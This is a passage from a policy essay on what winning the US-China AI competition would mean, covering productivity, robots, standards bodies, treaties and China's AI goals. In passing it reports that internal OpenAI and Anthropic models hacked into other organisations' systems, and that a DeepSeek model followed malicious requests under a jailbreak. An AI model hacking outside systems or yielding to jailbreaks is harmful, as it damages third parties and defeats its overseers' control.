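China is well ahead in the first row, level in the second and far behind in the third. Even Microsoft's figures imply that China has more users, about 150 million compared with 58 million in the US, because its population is much larger. But productivity is output per worker or per hour, so the percentage matters more here than the number of users.

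The surveys also differ in what they count as use. SAS found more Chinese organisations using generative AI, but slightly more American ones that had fully implemented it. In McKinsey's survey, Greater China and North America were probably about level in regular use of AI for work. The survey reports that 25% of respondents in Greater China and 15% in North America used AI regularly for work, and that another 31% and 42% used it both for work and privately. The two groups add up to 56% and 57%, exactly the overall rates, so the first group probably contains only people who use AI for work but not privately.

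The choice of companies can change the answer even more. Deloitte and HKU's *AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) surveyed just over 100 senior executives in mainland China and Hong Kong, 44% of them from firms with more than 5,000 employees. Suppose 80% of large firms and 20% of small ones use AI, and only one firm in a hundred is large. The true adoption rate would be about 21%, but a survey with the index's mix of firms would find 46%. Even a perfectly random sample of 100 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

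Some American adoption depends on Chinese open-weight models, which CSIS raises as a further difficulty. By this definition, Airbnb's use of Qwen still counts as an American gain because an American company gets more work done.

CSIS doubts the common assumption among American writers that China is better at putting AI to use. China's relatively low use of cloud computing makes it harder for firms to install and update AI, while three American companies supply more than half of the world's cloud infrastructure. Ding has also argued that China is weaker at spreading new technologies through its economy than at inventing them. If so, his theory implies that the United States has the advantage.

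### Factory robots

China has its clearest lead in factories. CSIS reports that China had 2,027,200 industrial robots in operation in 2024, more than five times America's 393,700. But Microsoft's estimates imply that China also has about 4.4 times as many people of working age, so its lead in robots per working-age person is only about 16%.

A robot that repeats the same weld all day may not use AI at all. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The State of Industrial Robotics* expects robots to rely on AI much more in the near future, which would make today's robot count a better guide to future productivity. It found that Japanese and European companies supplied about 85% of the traditional industrial robot market, and that China was more competitive in cheaper, more flexible machines that depend more on software. Future robots may be more like these machines.

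Kyle Chan's testimony for Brookings describes how Chinese companies are making and testing humanoid robots. Unitree said it made more than 5,000 in 2025. The carmakers Xiaomi and NIO are trying out humanoids on assembly lines, and local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots by hand to produce training data. Chan thinks America has some of the best robot software and the leading self-driving cars, but may struggle to manufacture on the same scale as China. Production figures don't show whether a humanoid does a job more cheaply than a person or an ordinary robot arm, and a trial on an assembly line may end without the company adopting the robot.

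### The 1,181 companies

In August 2026 RAND published *AI Development in the United States and China*, which compares 743 American and 438 Chinese companies. RAND built its dataset from public information and did not send the companies a questionnaire, although Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, presents the study as a survey. RAND wanted to test two worries in Washington: that American companies had bet too heavily on one technical approach, and that China was ahead in putting AI into robots and industry.

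The researchers began with 26,629 candidate companies from lists of AI companies and from databases of careers, scientific papers and patents, as Huxiu's *兰德报告揭示中美AI竞争新维度* (2026) explains. They kept businesses that developed their own AI and dropped those that only installed other companies' systems or supplied computing power or data. An AI search agent then looked up the same facts about every company, including its industry, what kind of product it sold, where its models came from and whether it had released their weights.

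Companies in the two countries were technically similar. About 19% in each country developed general-purpose foundation models, and 28% of American companies and 27% of Chinese ones used transformers, the design behind today's leading chatbots. RAND found no sign that Chinese companies were concentrating on other designs, though it couldn't determine the design for 56% of the American companies and 68% of the Chinese ones.

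The companies differed much more in what they made and for whom. The table below adds the approximate number of companies, calculated from the percentages and the size of each sample. The figures for humanoid robots come from Huxiu's *兰德报告揭秘中美AI产业* (2026).

| Field or product | Chinese developers | American developers |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 30% (about 130) | 15% (about 110) |
| Transport | 26% (about 115) | 15% (about 110) |
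| Energy | 12% (about 55) | 6% (about 45) |
| Humanoid robots | 12% (about 55) | 2% (about 15) |
| Health and life sciences | 17% (about 75) | 28% (about 210) |
| Scientific research | 5% (about 20) | 10% (about 75) |
| Software only | 26% (about 115) | 61% (about 455) |

China and the United States have nearly equal numbers of companies developing AI for industry outside humanoid robots, although the percentages suggest that China is far ahead. Chinese developers are concentrated in manufacturing and transport partly because China has fewer developers in other fields. The count also gives a start-up with ten employees the same weight as the carmaker BYD. The Chinese figures are minimums because Chinese companies publish less about themselves.

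RAND tested the search agent by having people check 25 randomly chosen companies, and kept only the kinds of information on which the people and the agent agreed more than 90% of the time. With a sample this small, an agent that was right about 23 of the 25 companies could still be wrong about roughly a quarter of all companies. A gap as large as the one between 61% and 26% would probably remain despite such errors, but smaller ones might not.

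The dataset also contains little information about adoption, because RAND excluded companies that only use AI. One hint is that 57% of the Chinese developers belonged to diversified groups, compared with 29% of the American ones, and 16% worked mainly for their own parent company, compared with 10%. A carmaker that develops AI for its own factories doesn't have to persuade a customer to try it, while an independent American start-up does but can sell to any carmaker.

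### Can anyone win at growing?

Both countries can grow at once, and as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark, nobody speaks of a "GDP race." An American patient can benefit from a drug that a Chinese company discovered with AI. When Chinese factories become more efficient, foreign customers get some of the gain through lower prices. CSIS notes that competition for state support has cut Chinese companies' profits, and that total profits in electric vehicles dropped by a third between 2017 and 2024.

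Realists, who see international politics as a struggle for security between states, reply that a country can grow richer and still become less safe if its rival grows faster. ChinaTalk's interview with Ding, *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, includes the line "Economic power is the most fungible and transferable currency." A government can turn wealth into ships, subsidies, foreign aid or research as needed.

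Whether that matters depends on how large the difference is and how long it lasts. If two equal economies grow at 3% and 2% a year, the faster one is 22% larger after twenty years, enough to pay for a much bigger navy at the same tax rate. A one-time gain adds much less. If American firms got the whole 1.4% gain that executives expect over three years and Chinese firms got nothing, the American defence budget would be 1.4% bigger at an unchanged share of GDP. Nuclear deterrence weakens the realist reply further.

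The definition therefore works if it means a lead over a long period, and a threshold would help. One could say that America wins if, for a decade, AI raises its annual productivity growth by at least half a percentage point more than it raises China's. Economists would argue about the estimate, but the American government could find out that it was losing. It would still have no reason to regret Chinese growth that did America no harm.

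### Staying stable while jobs change

Anthropic counts resilience, meaning political stability during the economic transition, as one of four fronts in the competition. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) similarly describes the competition as a test of each country's system of government and economic model. Resilience is relevant to productivity because a country can raise output per worker by producing more or by employing fewer people.

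The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed predicted that AI would raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over three years, so nearly half of the productivity gain would come from having fewer workers. In an economy with 160 million workers, roughly the size of America's, that cut would be about 1.1 million jobs. Employees, by contrast, predicted that AI would raise employment by 0.5%.

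Angry workers and voters can stop AI from spreading. In the earlier example, country B gained 3.5% because its AI reached half of the economy. If strikes, lawsuits or new laws had stopped it at 20%, B would have gained only 1.4% and lost to A. A country that spends money on retraining and unemployment benefits may therefore gain more than one that saves the money but meets more resistance.

Kahl and Mitre see different pressures in the two countries. Beijing hopes that automation will make up for an ageing workforce, while in America the prospect of mass unemployment could cause serious instability. China's position is easier if robots replace people who are retiring, but automation may not coincide with retirement, and a 40-year-old who loses a factory job to it is no better off for living in an ageing country.

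A government can suppress protests without helping anyone who has lost a job, so a lack of unrest doesn't necessarily show that a country is resilient. A better test would be how many displaced workers find new jobs within a year, and how much less they earn. These figures would also show trouble earlier than an election or a riot.

### Skills, electricity and patience

A government that defines winning this way should put more of its effort into helping organisations adopt AI. On Ding's theory, the most valuable investment is in ordinary technical skills, so that a small manufacturer in Iowa can find someone to connect a model to its machines. Kahl and Mitre recommend tax credits and grants for AI in manufacturing, logistics and energy, along with retraining and stronger unemployment benefits. China's AI+ programme pursues a similar aim with national adoption targets.

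Electricity is a more obvious American weakness. Chan reports that China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and that its additions over four years equal the entire American power grid. He also cites a forecast that American data centres will use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than double their use in 2024 and about 9% of the country's demand. He recommends faster permits and grid connections, and more transformers and transmission lines. Factories will need more power too as they electrify and automate, so a government that gives data centres priority could slow the firms that are supposed to use the AI.

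Firms also have to trust AI enough to reorganise work around it. If a clerk checks every answer from start to finish, the company pays for both the clerk and the model. Outside testing, clear rules on who pays for mistakes and an easy way to report failures could let firms safely check less. Safety measures may therefore speed up adoption over several years, even if they delay a release by a month.

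This strategy gives little reason to take risks to develop frontier models faster. In the earlier example of two countries deciding whether to hurry, suppose the country with faster growth ends up with 55 units and the other with 45. Hurrying is then worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below about 3.3%, just above the 2% risk of the careful path. Even this threshold assumes that hurrying raises the chance of winning from 50% to 70%, which is doubtful if the real shortage is of people who know how to use existing models. The exception is again a model that can automate research and keep its owner years ahead. Anyone who expects such a model should either accept that this race carries the same risks as the race to AGI or explain why it is safer.

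Diffusion has its own dangers, because governments and firms can hastily deploy a model that its developer built carefully. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe two. Repeated disruptions could weaken institutions until one failure sets off others and society can't recover. Competition could also push people to hand more and more decisions to AI until humans no longer control the result, even if each system does what its users want.

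Ordinary AI breakdowns would cancel only a small part of the productivity gain. If half of an economy relies on AI and that half loses 30% of its output during a week-long failure, the country loses about 0.3% of its annual output, less than a tenth of B's 3.5% gain. The loss could be far greater if the power grid, banks and hospitals all depended on the same model and failed together. A hospital can protect itself by keeping enough staff who know how to work without AI. Those staff would lower its measured productivity in every year without a failure, so a government that rewards hospitals for productivity alone would encourage them to let those skills disappear.

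## Winning as writing the standards and rules

By this definition, a country wins if other countries adopt its standards. A hospital that buys an AI system needs to know how to connect it, how to test it and what the law allows. Committees, suppliers and legislators each decide part of this, and people use the word "standards" for all of it. Bessent wants no country but the United States to set the global standard, but it is unclear from this goal which kind he means.

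A formal standard is a technical document that experts in a recognised body have agreed on. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI, for example by making someone responsible for each system and assessing that system's risks. A company can hire an outside auditor to certify that it complies.

A de facto standard is a product or format so common that others have to adapt to it. One example is the format that many programs use to send requests to AI models. OpenAI devised it for its own service, and no committee voted to make it a standard. DeepSeek's service accepts the same format, so a customer can switch by changing a few lines of code.

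Political rules determine what people may do with AI. The European Union's 2024 AI Act bans some forms of "social scoring", such as denying people a public service because of unrelated behaviour.

Success with one kind of standard doesn't guarantee much benefit, or success with another kind. OpenAI's format spread around the world, which made it easier for customers to leave OpenAI. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) describes Chinese open models such as Qwen as the bedrock of academic research and industrial use in many countries. But a university that builds on Qwen doesn't accept China's censorship laws by doing so.

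### How a committee makes a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI, SC 42, which first met in Beijing in 2018. Each country joins through one national body. China's is a government agency, while America's is ANSI, a private organisation that brings together experts from companies and elsewhere and also runs the committee's secretariat.

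A national body usually proposes a new standard. Work begins if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and at least five promise to supply experts. The experts draft the text in a working group, where they are supposed to give their own technical judgement and reach consensus. National bodies comment on the draft and then vote. It passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Every country has one vote, so neither America nor China alone can impose or block a standard.

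A standard commonly takes about three years to develop. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, models will be able to handle tasks about 500 times as long by the time the standard appears. The committee is therefore better suited to agreeing on vocabulary and good management than on tests for frontier models.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency, so its members are governments, though companies can join its technical work and submit proposals. Study groups discuss these proposals and prepare a draft. For most technical subjects, members then have four weeks to comment, and the draft becomes a standard if nobody raises a serious objection. For subjects that affect regulation, the ITU formally consults governments, and one government's opposition at the final meeting can block approval.

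These bodies' standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. They still matter because World Trade Organization rules require governments to base technical regulations on suitable international standards. A ministry with few engineers may also find it easier to copy an ITU standard than to write its own.

### Does taking part bring influence?

China has become much more active in these bodies. The US-China Business Council found that the number of ISO committee secretariats held by China rose by about 70% between 2011 and 2020. A secretariat organises meetings and circulates drafts, which gives the country holding it early information and some control over the timetable. But secretariats have to be neutral, and the count covers every subject, including ships and screws, so the increase is weak evidence about AI.

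Counting documents is no better. *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* (Mok 2025) reports that ITU groups had published more than 150 AI-related standards, but the total doesn't show who wrote them or whether anyone uses them. The American AI Action Plan (as reproduced by AGORA) criticizes Chinese companies for trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom had made proposals on facial recognition at the ITU by 2019. But proposals can fail, as Huawei's did when it promoted New IP, a redesign of the internet's basic protocols, at the ITU around the same time. Western governments and internet engineers objected that it could give states more control over users, and the ITU didn't adopt it.

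China's activity hasn't pushed America out either. In November 2026 ITU members re-elected their American secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, with 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. Washington had sponsored her, and nobody stood against her, though Mok had thought China might back a challenger from a developing country. She runs the organisation but doesn't write its standards, so her victory is better evidence of America's diplomatic standing than of its influence on technical texts.

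### What Huawei got from 5G

The contest over 5G mobile networks is a good test of whether work on standards brings money or power. Companies from many countries wrote the specifications through 3GPP, an industry partnership. If a specification requires a patented technique, the patent's owner can charge everyone who makes a compatible phone, but normally has to promise reasonable terms.

In 2016, 3GPP decided how 5G would correct errors in radio signals. It chose polar codes, which Huawei had championed, for control signals and a method backed by Qualcomm and others for the main flow of data. By most counts, Huawei later declared more 5G patents than any other company.

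Huawei reported about $560 million in patent income for 2022, while Qualcomm's licensing business earned more than $6 billion that financial year, about eleven times as much. The comparison is a little unfair to Huawei, because Qualcomm also earned money from older mobile generations, and Huawei can use its own patents to pay less to license other companies' patents. Companies also declare their own patents essential to a standard, and many of those patents turn out not to be. Even with these caveats, Huawei's income was not in proportion to its large number of contributions to standards.

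Power was even harder to obtain, because Huawei's position in the 5G standard couldn't make up for its dependence on foreign chips. The United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019 and cut it off from advanced chips in 2020. Britain then ordered its phone companies to remove Huawei's 5G equipment, citing the effect of the American restrictions.

America's restrictions on Huawei also hurt its own position in standards bodies for a while. Some American companies held back in meetings because they weren't sure whether they could legally discuss technology with Huawei. The Commerce Department changed its rules in June 2020 so that they could take part.

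AI standards may bring in even less money than 5G standards did. A standard for good management contains no patented technique to charge for, and many of the formats that connect AI systems are free for anyone to use.

### Standards for AI agents

The best current opportunity to write technical standards is in AI agents, which can work for hours, manage email and shop for their users. If an agent tries to book a hotel room, the hotel needs to know whose agent it is, whether that person has authorised the payment and whom to contact if something goes wrong. Businesses need a shared way to answer these questions, and many of the necessary standards don't exist yet.

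America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, started a programme for AI agent standards in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three kinds of work: support for industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST asked for public comments and planned meetings, starting in April, on what prevents particular industries from adopting AI.

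NIST wants the programme to spread benefits across the world while "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". These aims partly conflict, because a protocol that Chinese companies can use freely helps them too. But that isn't necessarily a loss for America. Suppose each country gets 5 units of benefit if they use separate standards. With a common standard, the country that wrote it gets 10 and the other gets 8. Each would rather write the standard, but would still do better adopting its rival's than splitting the market.

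The main exception is security. A country might sensibly refuse a common standard if it suspected a hidden weakness, or if the standard made surveillance easier. Open review by experts from both countries would help address suspicions of a hidden weakness, but it wouldn't resolve the disagreement over surveillance, which is political.

### Three invitations

Under the American plan, the State and Commerce departments are to use the country's position in diplomatic and standards bodies to promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence". The plan criticises several organisations, including the UN, the G7 and the ITU, for burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct. It also lists standards among the American products that allies should adopt. It gives no way to tell whether Chinese influence has fallen. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, considers governance the weakest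 layer of America's AI stack.

China published its own 13-point plan in July 2025, three days after the American one. ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) reports that the plan calls for talks between national standards bodies and for work through the ITU, ISO and IEC. According to PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans*, it also calls for an international framework based in the UN that respects national sovereignty. Mok argues that China prefers UN bodies because governments run them, which would leave companies and civil society with little say. That motive is plausible, but small countries can also prefer UN bodies for the simpler reason that they get a vote there.

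At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned of an AI "monopoly", as Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* reported. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding treaty in Shanghai a year later, on 16 July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Brazil and Serbia also joined, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Fudan University (2026) recorded seven more signatories on 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania.

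Signing a treaty does not by itself bring it into force. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026), making China the first of 38 founding members to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organisation was not yet fully operational.

Three days after that vote, President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories that day. The next day's list, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has nine governments and nine companies. It adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omits the Japanese company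 Sakana AI.

The Paris Call has a published text, unlike Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training. They also promise to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers, and all the signatories promise to publish non-sensitive test results in a common format.

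The most promising commitment in the Paris Call is to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so its strength depends on what those authorities require. If a government has no safety standard for frontier models, developers there have nothing to comply with. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak, and notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. Bessent took part in the discussion, but the United States didn't sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

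| Effort | Who has joined | What binds them |
|---|---|---|
| ITU decisions on AI, November 2026 | 179 states took part | The decisions guide the ITU's work; countries can ignore the resulting standards |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members, one of which had approved the treaty by early November | A treaty whose announced aims are cooperation and safe development, with no stated limits on AI systems |
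| Paris Call | 9 governments and 9 companies | Their own promises, with no penalty for breaking them |
| EU AI Act | 27 member states | Law, with fines for companies |

*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) describes the decisions that ITU members reached by consensus at a three-week conference in Doha. The decisions support international AI standards and assistance for developing countries that want to use AI. They are mild, since 179 governments are unlikely to agree on anything that constrains one of them much.

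Governments also choose between forums based on the host and the text. An earlier Paris declaration, in February 2025, called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. China and 57 others signed it, but the United States and Britain didn't, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). Britain signed the November 2026 text and China didn't, which left the United States as the only one of the three to sign neither.

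### Do technical leaders write the rules?

Anthropic argues that the political systems that produce the most advanced AI will shape the rules and norms for its use. The White House makes a similar claim about the country with the largest AI ecosystem. If they are right, defining winning as writing the rules adds little, because a country that led at the frontier or in the market would also write them.

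The European Union is the clearest example of writing the rules without having a company at the frontier. It passed the first broad AI law among the major economies, and the law covers foreign companies that sell there. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models to document how their models work, among other duties. Developers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code for meeting these duties, but Meta refused.

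Europe's influence comes from about 450 million customers whom companies don't want to lose. But the AI Act doesn't apply to military systems, and a company can hold a product back from Europe and sell it elsewhere. The EU has also become less confident. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. It was under pressure from industry and Washington, and the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. A government can write rules for a technology it doesn't lead in, but it still needs engineers to define terms like "accurate" or "robust" in ways a company can test.

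Technical leaders do influence that kind of detail, because they know what their models can do and which tests are practical. The Paris Call commits developers to support outside testing in ways "consistent with existing practices", which suits companies that already have them. So Anthropic's claim is partly right. Being ahead helps a country's experts fill in the rules, but it doesn't give their government a majority in a committee or authority over another country's market.

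America has also made its main safety rule very hard for other governments to copy, because they can't read it. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Trump administration created what amounts to a licensing system for frontier models during 2026 but kept its terms secret.

### Trust as an advantage

A government that wants to write the rules has to send experts to meetings for years, help other countries with problems they care about, and show that its own companies follow the practices it recommends. A hundred full-time experts at $300,000 each would cost $30 million a year, less than many companies spend on a single cluster of chips. Getting companies to follow the recommended practices is harder to achieve with money.

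America has an advantage in published safety work. Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Both CAISI and Anthropic have a stake in that comparison, but other countries can repeat such a test, so a buyer in Brazil, for example, doesn't have to trust Washington's results.

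Accidents can destroy this advantage quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models they used internally had hacked into other organisations' systems. Within weeks, China's state broadcaster asked why America wanted to limit other countries' models before investigating its own companies. It wanted the Americans to disclose their rules and submit to outside audits.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, says much of this was already under way. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. The think tank suggests that America brief Chinese officials on the OpenAI incident and take their questions, and that both countries publish their research on keeping AI under control. It quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who calls honesty about such incidents "a huge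 way to influence China". An accident can therefore increase demand for rules while reducing trust in the country responsible, though honesty about the accident may restore some of that trust.

This affects whether a country should hurry. Suppose it has a 50% chance of getting its rules adopted. If it hurries and nothing goes wrong, its better technology raises the chance to 55%. If it hurries and has a public accident, the chance falls to 20%. Hurrying is worthwhile only if the probability of an accident is below about 14%. If better technology would raise the chance to 70% instead, the limit would be 40%, so the case for hurrying depends heavily on whether technical leaders write the rules. In either case, an embarrassing break-in would be enough to count as an accident, and break-ins are much more likely than disasters.

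### Rules that lock rivals out

A country can also use safety rules to remove competitors. A ban on releasing the weights of powerful models would hurt Chinese developers most, because many of their best models are open. A rule requiring companies to share their models would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic in the same way. Costly tests favour large companies in any country. A $5 million audit is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, and 10% for one that earns $50 million.

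The Chinese broadcaster's other condition for talks was that both sides distinguish "a genuine security threat" from ordinary technological competition. That demand is reasonable, even if it would also be convenient for Beijing. Beijing has some reason to be suspicious, because American officials have defended the same chip controls both as protection against dangerous uses and as a way to stay ahead. There is reason to be suspicious of China too, since an organisation that invites everyone to write the rules in Shanghai could still leave out rules its host dislikes, such as limits on state surveillance.

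Governments can reassure a rival by tying a rule to a danger that outsiders can measure and applying it to any model that reaches a set threshold. For example, governments could have required special safeguards for any model that succeeded at least half the time in the network attack that British and American testers simulated in July. That rule would have covered the two most successful models but not Kimi K3. American companies would have disliked it, but Beijing would have struggled to call it a trick to hold China back.

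## What the Chinese government is trying to achieve

All six definitions of winning come from the American debate, and the Chinese government hasn't said which of them, if any, it accepts. Its plans mostly concern the use of AI throughout the economy, so they come closest to the American goal of faster productivity growth. But the government is also spending heavily on chips, some of China's leading AI companies say they want to build AGI, and the Communist Party's theory journal has published a warning about an intelligence explosion. Specialists on China disagree about which of these facts matters most.

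### Seventy per cent of what?

The best-known Chinese goal, to be the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030, has no agreed measure. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets targets that look more precise. The "penetration rate of new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" is to exceed 70% by 2027. Smart terminal devices include phones, computers, cars and robots with AI in them. By 2030, the "adoption rate" of these devices and agents is to exceed 90%, and the intelligent economy is to be "a major growth pole in China's economic development". By 2035, China is to have "fully entered the new intelligent economy and smart society development stage".

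The State Council gave no starting figure and didn't explain whether the percentages refer to people, companies or devices. If the 2027 target refers to organisations that use generative AI, China may have passed it a year before announcing it, since the software company SAS put their share at 83% in July 2024. If it refers to working-age people who use AI, the share would have to more than quadruple in about two years from the 15.4% that Microsoft estimated in November 2025. Officials therefore have a lot of room to declare success. Even meeting the target might be weak evidence of higher productivity, because a farmer who buys a new phone could raise the adoption rate without using the AI on it.

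Under the initiative, the State Council wants AI to contribute to growth and also to help with elder care, teaching, policing and "maintaining and shaping national security". *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials as intent on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer. A Chinese official might therefore prefer a less productive system that the Party controls to a more productive one that it doesn't.

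Xi Jinping added an international aim in July 2026. He told a conference in Shanghai that China would help other countries develop AI, promote Chinese open-source models abroad and train foreign practitioners, according to *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026). This aim overlaps with the American goals of supplying the world with AI and writing the rules for it, but Xi did not name a market share that would count as victory.

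### One cautious line about AGI

China's five-year plans guide budgets and officials' priorities across the government. The latest plan, released in March 2026, covers 2026 to 2030. Economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the previous plan (DigiChina, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, 2026).

Only one phrase in the 15th Five-Year Plan concerns AGI, and translators render it differently. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) translates it as "exploring pathways towards AGI development", while the writer Johanna Costigan, in the DigiChina forum, has "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI". The Chinese term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Costigan says the term emphasises how many uses a system has, while American definitions of AGI usually emphasise how closely a system matches human intelligence.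 A Chinese official could therefore think the country had achieved general-purpose AI with a system that no American lab would call AGI.

This was still the first time AGI had appeared in a major national plan. But the government set no date, budget or test of success for it, and Premier Li Qiang left it out of his annual government work report. The wording lets researchers work on AGI without committing the country to building it.

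Other parts of the plan are much more combative. Chorzempa quotes a call to "storm heavily fortified positions" and a reference to "fierce international competition". He finds the plan strikingly similar to the American AI Action Plan, since both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, want to speed up its development and use, and support open models despite the safety risks. He sees the biggest difference in the role of the state, which in China is supposed to build up domestic suppliers and in America is mainly supposed to avoid interfering. So Beijing believes it is in a competition, but the plan describes it mostly in terms of industry and independence from foreign technology.

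### Efficiency, adoption and machines

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has given the clearest account of how China's aims differ from those of the United States. "The goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI," Chan (2026) told a House committee in April. He thinks they want a general-purpose technology that will improve manufacturing, medicine, education and government. A month earlier, he argued in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese companies compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines.

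Efficiency means getting more from each chip. Many Chinese models activate only some of their parameters for each word they process, which saves computation. Developers also store the parameters less precisely, which saves memory but makes the answers worse if taken too far. Storing the 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot's Kimi K3 at four bits each instead of eight would reduce the memory they fill from 2.8 terabytes to 1.4, so half as many chips could hold the model. American labs use the same methods, but Chan thinks they are much more central to Chinese research.

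Chinese companies pursue adoption largely by giving models away and selling services around them. They are also putting AI into physical machines. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have launched a phone whose assistant can operate apps by itself, and Chinese robotaxi companies are expanding in cities around the world. "Embodied AI", meaning AI in robots and vehicles, is one of the targets of a new $138 billion state venture capital fund.

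In June, Chan said on a Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), that the Chinese are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". "AGI-pilled" is Silicon Valley slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. Others who follow Chinese policy agree. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) describes a meeting in Tokyo where a Chinese academic said there was some interest in AGI, but that it drove neither Party policy nor most investment.

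Chan's contrast is slightly oversimplified because it partly compares American companies with the Chinese government. The Trump administration isn't united behind AGI either. Sriram Krishnan, who defined victory as market share, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. Both governments want industrial strength and widespread use of AI, and several leading labs in both countries say they want AGI.

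Chinese and American labs differ most in how much they can spend on AI. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

### Signs of a larger ambition

Chan names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions who talk about AGI. They matter because they run two of the companies most likely to build it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that Wu had made AGI Alibaba's primary objective, and lists Alibaba among the companies aiming for superintelligence.

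Other Chinese companies now talk about AI that improves itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The author's impression is that Chinese companies are becoming convinced of AGI but not of superintelligence. If so, they may see AGI as a very good product and not as a route to world domination, which would give them less reason to take extreme risks to get it first. But they may change their minds about superintelligence if they begin automating their own research.

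China's interest in robots is compatible with pursuing AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, both think that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. If they are right, a factory full of robots is also a place to do AGI research, so the same spending could serve both aims.

China's effort to make its own chips is equally ambiguous evidence of whether its government wants AGI. Chan describes the effort as "Manhattan Project-like", the phrase the congressional commission used for an American programme to build AGI. Chinese factories are trying to raise their output of advanced chips fivefold in one to two years. China would need those chips to build AGI, but it would also need them if it wanted AI in every hospital and car, or if it only feared another American embargo.

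Anthropic's case for chip controls rests on the assumption that the Party is highly motivated to lead in AI, and the language of the five-year plan supports this. But a government can be determined to lead in manufacturing, or to stop depending on foreign suppliers, without wanting to reach AGI first.

After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use that term for AI, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). That polite reply does not show whether China plans to build AI far beyond human ability. When Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen, Xi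 called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

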